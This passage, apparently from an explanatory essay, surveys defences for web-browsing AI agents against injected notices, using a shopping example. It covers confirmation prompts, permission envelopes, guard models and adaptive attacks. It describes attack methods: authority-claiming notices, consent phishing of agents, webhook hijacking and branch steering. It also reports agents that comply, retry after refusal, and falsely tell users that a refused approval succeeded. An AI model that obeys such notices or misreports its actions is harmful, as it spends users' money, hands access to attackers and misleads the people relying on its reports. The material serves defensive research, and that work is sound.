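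An agent that asks for confirmation 98% of the time and places one order a week would skip asking about once a year. GPT-5.6 Sol scores two points lower on payments than GPT-5.5, but nobody can tell whether that is a real decline without knowing the number of test cases.

OpenAI's descriptions of these tests don't mention injected text, so the rates probably show how agents behave when nobody is trying to stop them from asking. A model could ask about every payment in such a test and still skip confirmation when an injected notice waives it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newest model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions in realistic browsing tests. Those tests are closer to the shop example, though an unauthorised transaction can have causes other than a notice.

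### What a missed action costs

A developer could give the decision to a separate model that only rates the risk of each click before the agent makes it. In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,939 actions from 193 real websites to train and test such models. Trained annotators explored each site and labelled its buttons and links with one of three risk levels. Safe actions, such as using a search bar, have no lasting effect. Low-risk actions, such as adding an item to a cart, have minor, reversible effects on the user alone. High-risk actions, such as sending an email or deleting an account, may be irreversible, affect other people or have legal or financial consequences.

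The user chooses the level of risk at which the agent must stop and ask. She can then approve the action, reject it so that the agent looks for a safer one, or do it herself. If a shopper set the threshold at "low", the agent would ask her each time it put something in the basket.

Rating a dangerous click as safe is a much worse error than rating a harmless one as dangerous. The agent goes ahead without asking the user, whereas the opposite error only makes her answer an unnecessary question. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model that catches 95% of risky actions still misses one in 20, which they consider intolerable for payments and legal commitments. If the errors were independent, the model would have a 64% chance of missing at least one of 20 risky actions.

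The general-purpose models of the time fell far short of 95%. Without special training, GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught between 24% and 59% of high-risk actions, depending on the test and on whether they read a screenshot or an accessibility tree. Models that reasoned before answering were more accurate overall, but in most tests they caught fewer high-risk actions than comparable models that didn't. GPT-4o mini caught more, up to 80%, but it was often wrong about other actions.

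Training on the dataset helped a great deal. The best small model caught 90% of high-risk actions on sites it had never seen, if it had trained on other sites of the same broad kind. It caught only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which the researchers had kept out of training entirely. These models are all from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But Zheng and colleagues deliberately left out adversaries, so none of the models was tested under attack.

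In the error analysis, models often rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk because of its label, although clicking it usually just opens the next page. They made the same mistake with the intermediate pages of a passport application, where nothing happens until the applicant presses "Submit". If a shopping agent asks for confirmation at "Checkout", the shopper has to answer before she knows the delivery charge, and the agent has to ask again before it places the order. By then, she may feel that she has already answered.

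### When the model decides whether to ask

Jones and colleagues found that text that makes a risky action look routine can also stop the model from asking the user to confirm it. Confirmations are therefore a poor backstop for training if the model decides when to ask, because they fail in the same cases as the training.

A second model helps somewhat if it reads different text from the agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier can review actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed those so that the agent couldn't argue, for example, that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. The classifier doesn't see web pages or other tool output either, so an injected notice can't reach it directly.

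The classifier can still mistake a user's words for consent, which matters for waivers. In a test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly accepted something the user had said as consent, such as a vague request to tidy up some work or approval of a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence" and says it hasn't found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes the problem without unacceptable drawbacks.

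Nobody planted false evidence in those cases. In the shop, the shopper's original request to buy the item and the order she approved last week can both look like approval. A model that treats either as consent to today's total makes a mistake even without an injected notice.

### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code's permission prompts give some idea of how users respond when an agent asks for confirmation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex.

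The approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention to the prompts. If three in every 100 prompts ask for something the user should refuse, a careful user will approve 97% of them, but so will someone who refuses three at random. If only one in a thousand is bad, a rate of 97% would suggest that users are too cautious. To judge attention from the rate, one has to know how many prompts users should have refused, and most of Claude Code's prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

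Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, which shows that they do push back on some questions. But people can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention either.

In a controlled test, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused just six that the classifier allowed.

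Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could tiredness, and the people who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with.

The figures probably understate how well shoppers judge confirmation prompts. The testers weren't risking their own code, and a dangerous command can be hard to spot among other commands, while a shopper can easily see that a total is twice what she expected. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing prompts with its classifier. Even so, 17% is a very low refusal rate for the start of a session, before many prompts had worn anyone down.

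People who grow tired of prompts can also turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched to a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. If a shopper turns off confirmation because an agent asked too many questions about her basket, an attacker no longer needs an injected notice to make the agent skip it.

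### Consent dialogues and browser warnings

Researchers had found similar behaviour long before web agents existed. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed versions of a consent dialogue to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, who might be expected to care what they were agreeing to. Over half answered in less than eight seconds, too quickly to have read the text. The more the dialogue resembled a software licence agreement, the more often users accepted. Polite wording, and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary, made them less likely to accept.

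Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of licence agreements had trained people to click "accept" on anything that looked like one. A developer who makes an agent's payment question look like a cookie banner will probably trigger that habit, even without meaning to.

Studies of web browsers show that people don't ignore every warning. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), studied more than 25 million warnings shown by Chrome and Firefox. Firefox users continued past about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings, and Chrome users past about a quarter. For warnings about a site's security certificate, the figures were a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. The two browsers had different users as well as different warnings, so the differences can't all be attributed to design, but a range from 10% to 70% would be unlikely if nobody read the warnings.

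People are also more likely to heed a warning that interrupts them. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong sent simulated phishing messages to 60 people. Of those who saw a warning that blocked the page until they made a choice, 79% heeded it. Only one person heeded a warning that appeared beside the page. Chrome's agent keeps a log of its steps for the user to follow, and Watch Mode relies on the user watching. On this evidence, neither is a good substitute for an agent that stops and asks.

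Changing a warning's appearance can slow habituation. Anthony Vance and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), combined brain scans and eye tracking with a three-week field experiment on permission warnings for phone apps. People heeded the warnings less and less over the three weeks, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

Developers of web agents can't simply copy this, because a user who expects each question to look different will find it harder to spot a fake one. Developers could instead vary the layout inside a frame that only the browser can draw, or keep one fixed design and ask so rarely that people don't get used to it.

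### Building a question that a notice can't remove

The prompt to confirm a payment should come from code, triggered by an event that the code can recognise without interpreting the page. Chrome's password trigger is a good pattern, because the browser holds the password and can always detect when a site needs it. A browser could hold the shopper's card in the same way and release it only after she approves. If an agent on the shop's site reads a notice that confirmation has been suspended and presses the payment button, it gets no card number, and the browser still asks the shopper to approve.

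This fails if the shop already has her card on file, because the browser can't distinguish the final click from any other. She would have to keep her card out of the shop's account or rely on her bank to ask for confirmation.

Where the confirmation question appears matters as much as what triggers it. Security engineers use the term "trusted path" for a channel between user and system that other programs can't imitate or write to. On some Windows computers, for example, users press Ctrl+Alt+Del before logging in. Ordinary programs can't intercept that key combination, so the user knows the password box is real. A web page can display a convincing fake browser window within the page, but it can't draw over the browser's own toolbar or on the user's phone.

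When the user is confirming an agent's action, there is a second requirement, that the agent can't answer the prompt itself. A program that controls the whole screen can press "Approve" as easily as any other button. A box in the shop's page meets neither requirement, while a prompt on the shopper's phone meets both unless the agent can control the phone too.

The question should take its details from the payment request itself rather than the agent's summary, because agents have been known to repeat an injected request when describing what they were about to do. The shopper needs to see who will receive the money, how much, and which account it will come from. European Union rules already require banks to do much of this. When a bank asks a customer to authenticate an online payment, it must show her the amount and the payee and tie the authentication code to both, so that the code stops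 working if either changes.

Suppose the seller has raised the total from £40 to £64 and the notice calls the increase a routine adjustment. An agent that believes the notice might ask the shopper to approve "your usual order", but the bank shows her £64. If the seller changes the total after she approves, the payment fails.

A user who is asked to confirm an action can only compare the details she is shown with what she had in mind, so the wording of her original request matters. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users to give specific instructions, because broad ones make it easier for hidden text to mislead the agent. A user who asked for one named item for no more than £40 will probably notice a charge of £64, but one who told the agent to sort out the week's groceries has no figure in mind to compare it with.

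Some shoppers won't want to approve every small purchase, and a developer can let them turn off confirmation as long as nobody else can. The user should do this in the browser or app's own settings. The agent must not be able to change the setting, which it otherwise could if it can open menus. For the same reason, Claude Code's classifier has a rule against the agent altering its own permissions.

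The setting should also be narrow. When users of Claude Code turn on auto mode, the software sets aside any standing permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, and keeps the narrower ones. A browser equivalent would allow "orders up to £30 from this shop" but refuse "all purchases". The agent would then still ask the shopper about the £40 order, despite the notice at the checkout. It would place a £25 order without asking, and the shopper has accepted in advance the risk that the seller has added something unwanted to it.

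Finally, the agent has to ask rarely enough that people read the question. In Anthropic's study, testers caught very little after 50 prompts. An agent that asks at every step could reach that number in a few orders, while one that asks only before money leaves the account would take almost a year of weekly shopping. Nobody has measured whether people stay attentive over 50 questions spread across a year, but they are likely to take more notice of a question they see once a week.

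If the agent asks for confirmation only before payments, its other actions go ahead without it. An injected notice could persuade the agent to type the shopper's address into an unfamiliar form, and she would not be asked. A developer could add a question before the agent sends personal data to a new site, and another before it sends a message, but each added question makes her slightly less likely to read the others. These questions are also harder to write well. To judge a payment, she needs to check only a name and an amount, but to judge a message she has to read all of it and think about who will receive it.

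Even a well-designed confirmation question can't show the user what the payment request leaves out. If the seller has added a subscription with a free first month, the amount and the recipient will both look right. The user would have to open the order page to find the subscription, and the seller controls that page.

Anthropic has decided that asking the user about every action isn't worth it. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, so that an automated classifier, rather than the user, would review each action. But Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

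## The case for enforcing permission outside the model

Suppose the software that releases the shopper's payment has her order on record, including the £40 limit. When the agent tries to pay, the software compares the payment request with the record. The notice at the checkout can cite a policy, a law or the shopper herself, and it can lead the model to request a payment of £64. The software still rejects the request, because £64 is over the limit and the notice isn't part of the comparison.

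People who favour this approach assume that attackers will sometimes fool the agent, and they want to limit what happens next. Software that compares each request with what the shopper has permitted works even when an attack uses new wording. Repeated attempts don't weaken this check, whereas they make attackers far more likely to succeed against a model. The software can also let matching requests through without asking, so the shopper gets fewer questions and may read them more carefully.

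### Hardy's compiler

The argument is older than web agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler let each user name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write to any file there.

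That directory also held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

The compiler had applied the company's authority to a file the user chose. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy: it uses one party's authority on an object that another party named, without checking that the authority was meant to cover that object.

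Hardy explains why checking file names didn't solve the problem. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in the system directory, because some users had a right to write there. It couldn't refuse only the billing file, because other files were sensitive too. Each new rule created a security hole or broke a legitimate program, until the condition for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

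His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The user hands the compiler a capability for her output file instead of a name. She can't hand over a capability for the billing file, because nobody has given her one.

A web agent is in the same position as the compiler. It acts with the authority of the user's logged-in session and saved card, but takes the seller, the total and the button from the page. Websites' existing defense against forged requests, in which one site makes a visitor's browser send an order to another, doesn't help here. It checks that each request came from the site's own form, and the agent fills in that genuine form.

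### An agent that only had to write a summary

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested how readily agents make this mistake, in an experiment run in June and published in October. The agents used the open-source framework browser-use, with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 as the model, and read pages as text. A test server treated everything they sent as coming from the logged-in user.

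In one scenario, an attacker used consent phishing against the agent instead of a person. The user asked the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. The attacker had added a two-sentence note that presented clearing an access review as part of the task. The note linked to a page on another site, where an outside application was requesting access to the user's account.

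The other scenario involved a webhook, a web address to which a service sends data whenever something happens in an account. The user asked the agent to finish any pending setup tasks in a guide, without naming an address. The attacker's note listed registering a webhook as one of those tasks and gave an address outside the company. Whoever controlled that address would have received the account's billing events from then on.

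Both notes are prerequisite notices. Unlike the notice in the shop example, they don't claim the authority of a policy or waive a confirmation. The experiment is still similar to that example, because the agent in the first scenario gives an approval that the service meant to get from the account holder.

| What the agent met | Runs | Runs in which the action completed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's note, no defence | 73 | 73 |
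| Attacker's note, check at the service | 70 | 0 |
| A user's request that named the action, with the check | 73 | 73 |
| Harmless note instead of the attacker's | 92 | 0 |
| Attacker's note, written policy in the prompt (Haiku 4.5) | 10 | 7 |
| The same policy, on pages with revealing labels (Haiku 4.5) | 10 | 1 |

Without a defence, the agents approved access in all 53 consent runs and registered the address in all 20 webhook runs. The consent page displayed a permission code containing the word "privileged" every time, and in ten of the runs it also included an instruction to review the details before approving. No agent sent a request when a harmless note replaced the attacker's. The attacker's note therefore caused the actions, but it contained a reason as well as a link or an address, so the runs don't show how much the wording contributed.

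Hossen then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a written policy that only the user's task could authorize an approval, that page text was untrusted, and that the agent should refuse unrelated requests for access. Seven of ten attacks still worked. With so few runs, the difference from ten out of ten could easily be due to chance. One of the ten legitimate approvals also failed to complete.

The same policy looked much better on another version of the pages, where only one attack in ten succeeded. On those pages, the addresses named each party's role, the underlying code marked the note as untrusted, and the consent page used standard OAuth vocabulary. A real attacker wouldn't label a note as untrusted. The two versions differed in several ways, so it's unclear which cue helped the model. A developer who tested only on the labelled pages would have greatly overrated the policy.

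### A comparison the page can't reach

The defence that stopped every attack was what Hossen calls the authority envelope gate, a check inside the service. Before the agent reads any page, the service receives a task envelope, which lists the exact permissions the user's task grants. The envelope names the application and account for an approval, and gives the full address for a webhook. A request for a summary grants neither permission, so its envelope is empty.

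When the agent sends a request, the service extracts the same values from it and looks for them in the envelope. If T is the user's task, E(T) its envelope and r the set of values in the request, the service completes the action only if

r ∈ E(T).

An attacker who writes on a page can influence r, because the agent may copy values from the page. But the attacker can't influence E(T), which depends only on the task and is fixed before the page loads.

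The gate did not make the agents more cautious. They sent the request in all 70 attack runs and often tried again after a refusal. The service rejected all 103 requests. These rejections were nearly inevitable, since an empty envelope permits nothing and the test server offered no other way to complete the action. The 73 completed runs are more informative, because a gate that refused everything would also have stopped every attack.

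Hossen also tested a request that differed from the task in one value. The user told the agent to approve an application's access to an archive account, but the page requested access to the main account. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight runs and didn't submit anything. If the envelope had named only the application, the service would have accepted Haiku's incorrect approval.

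### An envelope for the shop

The shopper's order could produce an envelope with four fields. The table compares it with three requests her agent might send after reading the notice about payment confirmation.

| Field | Task envelope | Ordinary order | Raised total | Added subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | the named shop | the named shop | the named shop | the named shop |
| Item | one of the named item | one of the named item | one of the named item | one of the named item |
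| Amount | at most £40 | £38 | £64 | £38 |
| Payments | one | one | one | one a month |
| Result | | accepted | rejected | rejected |

Each rejected request differs from the envelope in a single field. The service can catch the subscription only if the payment request declares it.

This envelope doesn't stop the ordinary order. The agent pays without asking, as the notice told it to, and the shopper loses her chance to check. To prevent this, the envelope needs a fifth field, proof that she approved this seller and amount in a window that the page can't write to. If the notice falsely claims that she has already approved, the service won't find the proof and will refuse the payment. Nobody has tested such an envelope against a waiver, and Hossen's gate didn't handle payments or price limits.

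A limit is also looser than an exact value. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a user says to pay $100, a spending cap of $500 doesn't entitle the agent to pay $499. In the shop, a seller who knew about the £40 limit could charge £39.99 for an item that normally costs £25.

### Chrome's critic and its lists of sites

A browser can check actions without help from the websites it visits. Chrome's agent has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews each action the main model proposes. Parker explains that the critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, and checks whether the action serves the user's goal. If the action doesn't, the critic vetoes it and the main model has to plan again. After repeated failures, the main model can return control to the user.

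The critic is outside the model that reads the page, and an attacker can't address it directly, but it is still a model making a judgement. In the shop, a payment clearly serves the goal of buying something, so the critic could correctly approve it even though the agent should have asked first. The critic might catch a raised total if the metadata includes the amount, but Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains.

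Chrome's design also restricts which sites the agent can use. A browser identifies a site by its origin, which combines the host name with the connection type and port. For each task, a gating function that receives no web content sorts the relevant origins into two sets. The agent may read pages from the read-only set, and may also click and type on pages from the read-writable set. If an advertisement comes from an origin in neither set, Chrome doesn't pass it to the model. Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set.

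These origin sets could have helped in Hossen's consent scenario, where the agent left the page it was summarizing and approved access on another site. They would help less in the shop, because the notice is on the same origin as the payment button, and the agent needs access to that origin to place the order.

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature, alongside limits on origins and human approval for financial transactions. Berschadski claims the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly". Neither he nor Parker reports how many attacks it catches or how many legitimate actions it refuses.

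Restricting an agent within a single site is harder, because the same click command can buy a product, post a reply or open an advertisement, depending on what is under the pointer. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a model judge each button separately. The model sees only the user's task, the button and the parts of the page that enclose it. Ordinary code then disables the buttons that the task doesn't need and hides or restricts text written by outsiders.

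A review can influence the judgement about the password-reset button only if it encloses that button in the page's structure. In a sample of more than 1,500 popular sites, only 1.2% of over 90,000 pieces of untrusted content lay on the path to something the agent could click. Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7% in the main tests. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it.

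Prismata is meant for honest sites where outsiders can post, so it doesn't cover a dishonest shop. Even on an honest site, it would leave the payment button active because the user's order requires it. It could still keep a waiver posted in a review from reaching the agent, if the task doesn't require reading reviews.

### AIRGuard and the cost of refusing

Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (May 2026) built *AIRGuard*, a guard that sits between an agent and its tools and combines fixed rules with judgement. For each action the agent proposes, the guard records the operation, its target, its effect and the piece of content that prompted it. It then checks whether the user's task, a trusted policy or the user's explicit consent covers the action.

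Web pages and tool results can give the agent information but not permission. AIRGuard can narrow the permissions for a step, but it can't widen them. It also estimates how risky the action is, and if the risk is high, it may ask the user, run the action in isolation or block it. An action that the permissions don't cover remains unauthorized even if its estimated risk is low. AIRGuard keeps a record of earlier steps, so it can detect when an agent reads a secret and then tries to send something over the network.

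The team tested it on two benchmarks. AgentTrap hides attacks in the instructions and scripts that people install to give agents new skills. DTAP-150 covers work with files, code, finance, law and telecoms. Both test whether outside text can redirect how an agent uses its existing permissions, though not with a notice on a shopping page.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without and with AIRGuard |
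|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% → 3.3% | 88% → 84% |
| AgentTrap, Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% → 8.8% | 94% → 90% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% |
| DTAP-150, Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% |
| DTAP-150, Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.3-codex | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% |

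The guard's effect on harmless tasks was small on AgentTrap but substantial on DTAP-150, where agents completed 11 to 18 percentage points fewer of them. An agent that fails one extra task in every six or so would annoy most users, and some would probably switch the guard off. In one AgentTrap case, the guard stopped the agent from running a script that would have inserted a hidden slide into a presentation. This prevented the attack, but the agent couldn't finish the presentation.

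Qin and colleagues also put AIRGuard's policy in the prompt for GPT-5.4-mini without enforcing it. The attack success rate on DTAP-150 fell only from 22% to 17%, while the full guard reduced it to 4%. The agent completed as many harmless tasks with the policy in its prompt as before. This agrees with Hossen's result that models often don't follow a written policy under attack.

AIRGuard's weak point is still its judgement. Of the 17 AgentTrap attacks that still succeeded against the two GPT models, 11 did so because AIRGuard didn't classify the decisive action as dangerous. A simple comparison avoids that mistake, but it needs exact values, which many of these tasks didn't supply.

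### Planning before looking at the screen

A developer can also stop page text from adding steps by having the agent write its whole plan before it reads anything. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, uses two models to do this. One receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a program. The other reads untrusted content and fills in values, such as a date or a price, but can't change the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy whenever the plan calls a tool.

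This works well when tools have clear meanings, such as "send this email to this person". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than spotlighting or prompt sandwiching, with a comparatively modest effect on usefulness. This is harder with a computer-use agent, because it normally looks at the screen before deciding on each click.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design by having the planner anticipate what the agent might see. For example, the plan might include a check for a cookie banner and a step to close it if there is one. The second model examines the screen to carry out these checks, and the planner never sees the screen. This makes plans far longer, averaging about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo.

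The agents also became much less capable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, when it could look at the screen before each step. With a fixed plan, it solved 31 of those 109 (28%) on the first attempt, and 62 (57%) when the best of five attempts counted. A real user can't rely on getting the best of five, especially if an earlier attempt has already placed an order. The comparison may also understate the loss, because the researchers limited the unprotected agent to 15 steps, and Claude's published score with 50 steps is considerably higher. The fixed-plan design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

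In the shop, a planner could write "ask the user, then pay" before the agent opened the page, and the notice couldn't delete that step. But if the planner wrote "if the shop requires confirmation, ask the user", the second model would read the notice on the page and report that confirmation wasn't required. The agent would then follow the plan and skip the question.

Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering. They demonstrated it with an advertisement disguised as a cookie banner, which led the agent to another site through a step already in its plan. They tried two defences, comparing the screen with the page's code and asking an independent model for a second opinion, and found ways around both. They left out CaMeL's usual policies on how tools may use data, because a click at a pair of coordinates doesn't carry enough meaning to apply such a policy.

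### When the user names no values

The most practical objection to an envelope is that people often don't say exactly what they want. A user who asks an agent to finish the setup tasks in a guide doesn't know the webhook's address, which is part of why they delegated the work. Hossen's gate gives such a task an empty envelope and rejects any address in the guide, even a legitimate one. The user then has to find the address and repeat the request with it.

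The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen. Every address in its guides was the attacker's, so it never tested whether the gate would refuse a legitimate address that the user hadn't named. The software that derived envelopes from tasks recognized only two sentence patterns and returned an empty envelope for anything else. In other runs, Hossen wrote the envelope by hand. The 73 successful runs therefore show that the gate works when the envelope is correct, but not that software can write correct envelopes for everyday requests.

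Sharma and colleagues' PAuth system addresses part of this problem. Each service receives the user's task and has a language model translate it into the call it should expect, including how to calculate any values the user didn't state. Suppose the user wants to use her Chase account to pay a quarter of her Citi balance. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but rejects one of $101 or one to anyone else.

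In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. The researchers assumed that the tasks were unambiguous, and the services cooperated and translated them correctly. PAuth also trusts each service about its own data, including a shop's prices, so a user who names an item but no price limit has no protection if the seller raises the price. For vague requests, Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent restate the task and have the user confirm it before work begins.

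That would help the user with her weekly groceries if the agent drafts the envelope from her request and past orders before it opens any shop's page. She could approve a list of shops and a total budget once. But the larger the budget, the more a dishonest seller could get the agent to spend.

### Services that see only a logged-in user

A service can't apply an envelope unless it knows that an agent is acting and receives the envelope through a channel that web pages can't write to. The test server had both from the start. An ordinary shop sees only its customer's session, and a dishonest shop has no reason to check anything. Hossen suggests that organizations could start with agents that work on their own applications, since they control both the agent and the application.

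For some actions, the browser can make the comparison instead. A request to register a webhook contains the full address, so the browser can check the address before sending the request. But an access approval may refer to details that only the service holds. A purchase with a saved card could have the same problem if the final click sends an order number and the total stays on the shop's server. The shopper's bank would then have to do the check.

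A system can also give the agent its own credential instead of the user's session. In Hagverdiyev's *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), the credential lists the actions and resources that a task permits, and the service checks each request against the list. A more secure version ties the credential to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it. Such a credential comes close to Hardy's capability, because the agent no longer has the user's full authority. But researchers wrote the permissions for each task by hand, so vague requests remain a problem.

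The gate also protects only the routes where it is installed, so an attacker who can't get an approval through one page may find another that has the same effect. In the shop, if only card payments are checked, a seller might direct the agent to pay with stored credit. Even on a protected route, the envelope has to include every value that matters. Hossen's envelope included the application and the account but not the extent of the access, which an attacker's application could set.

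### The agent's report after a refusal

A refused request can still reach the user through the agent's report. In 49 of the 53 consent runs where the gate stopped an attack, the agent listed approving the access review as a next step in its final answer, usually in the attacker's words. In two more, the agent said the access had been approved, although the service had refused it. The agent did not mention in any of the reports that the note was unrelated to the user's task.

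A user who trusts the report might open the link and approve the access herself. A gate that applied only to agents wouldn't protect her, because she would be the one clicking. Hossen recommends that the service tell the user directly what it decided, and that developers assume the agent's summary may contain page text. If the bank refuses the £64 payment, for instance, it should tell the shopper that the amount was over her limit before she reads her agent's advice to complete the order.

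Clearer refusals from the service may also lead to more accurate reports. In the webhook scenario, the error page said plainly that the service couldn't add the address, and every report told the user that the registration had failed. In the consent scenario, the error page said only that the agent couldn't complete the review. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

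### Two models and a handful of pages

Hossen's 73 successes in 73 runs don't show that such notices always work. The main experiment used two models, one framework and two scenarios, each with a single note from the attacker. Repeating a run on the same page shows how consistently an agent behaves there, but gives little evidence about other pages. The server also never asked for a password or a one-time code, as many real services do.

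Smaller tests on the labelled pages gave more varied results. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, completed the approval in four of ten runs, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B did so in all three. When Hossen put a less direct note in small print, Claude Haiku 4.5's completed approvals fell from ten in ten runs to four, and GPT-5.4's fell to none.

These differences matter less for the gate than for the agents, because the comparison gives the same answer whichever model sends the request. The gate's reliability depends on whether the envelope matches what the user wanted, which has not been tested for requests in people's own words.

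## Where the three approaches disagree and what the tests can decide

People who favour training the model, asking the user or enforcing permissions mostly agree on what goes wrong in the shop. They disagree about which safeguard will hold against someone trying to get around it. Tests could decide much of this, but they would need to show whether attack rates stay low when the attacker adapts, whether models behave in use as they do in tests, whether users catch what the model misses, and whether anyone can state an ordinary task's permissions in advance.

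### When the attacker adapts

A developer who reports that almost no injections succeed has often tested the defence against a fixed set of texts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and rewrites the text until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections. The attacks came from several kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 people. The originally reported attack success rate was near zero for most of the defences, and the new rate was above 90% for most of the 12.

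On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and the prompt sandwich, but attacks found by automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against a model trained with a successor to SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. Stacking several detectors didn't solve the problem either.

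Two of the printed examples are notices that claim authority. The one that got past the sandwich defense was written as an access policy and presented the attacker's steps as a prerequisite for the user's request. The sandwich defense only repeats that request, so it gives the model no reason to refuse a step that is supposedly needed to fulfill it. The one that got past one of the detectors cited a company's record-keeping policy and contained nothing openly hostile. The examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often successful attackers claim authority.

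In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues ran a similar test on web agents. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, they put pop-ups on mock versions of ten real websites. The pop-ups looked like routine verification checks, sign-in requests or permission requests, and the screenshot didn't show where their buttons led. They resemble the prerequisite notice, but none waived a confirmation.

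The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. One kind of agent worked from screenshots alone, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The adaptive attacker was a language model that had a description of the defence and could test up to ten versions of each page. An attack succeeded if the agent requested a file, typed into a fake sign-in form or granted a permission before the defence intervened. The table gives success rates before and after adaptation for some of the defences.

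| Defence | Screenshot and element list | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% (not adapted) | 92.0% (not adapted) |
| WARD-2B, a detector that screens pages | 87.0% → 92.0% | 91.5% → 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, a detector that screens screenshots | 15.9% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 78.3% |
| DeAction, a model that checks each action against the task | 70.4% → 74.1% | 60.9% → 88.3% |
| A written warning from the WASP benchmark | 93.7% → 97.4% | 97.2% → 98.7% |
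| Examples of cautious reasoning in the prompt | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |
| Average of all defences (11 and 10) | 81.4% → 92.0% | 78.2% → 91.9% |

Most of the defences had already failed against the original pop-ups, so adaptation explains only part of the failure. On an older benchmark whose pop-ups openly state the malicious task, WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction stopped every attack on the agent with the element list. Replacing open commands with routine-looking notices caused most of the failure. SnapGuard's good initial results were partly luck, because nearly all its alarms came from a measure of image complexity that happened to be triggered by plain borders in the screenshots.

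False alarm rates on normal tasks also varied. On clean pages and pages with a cookie banner, the detectors raised no false alarms. DeAction raised them in 5 of 60 runs without the element list and in 43 of 60 with it, which would stop a shopping agent too often for it to be of much use.

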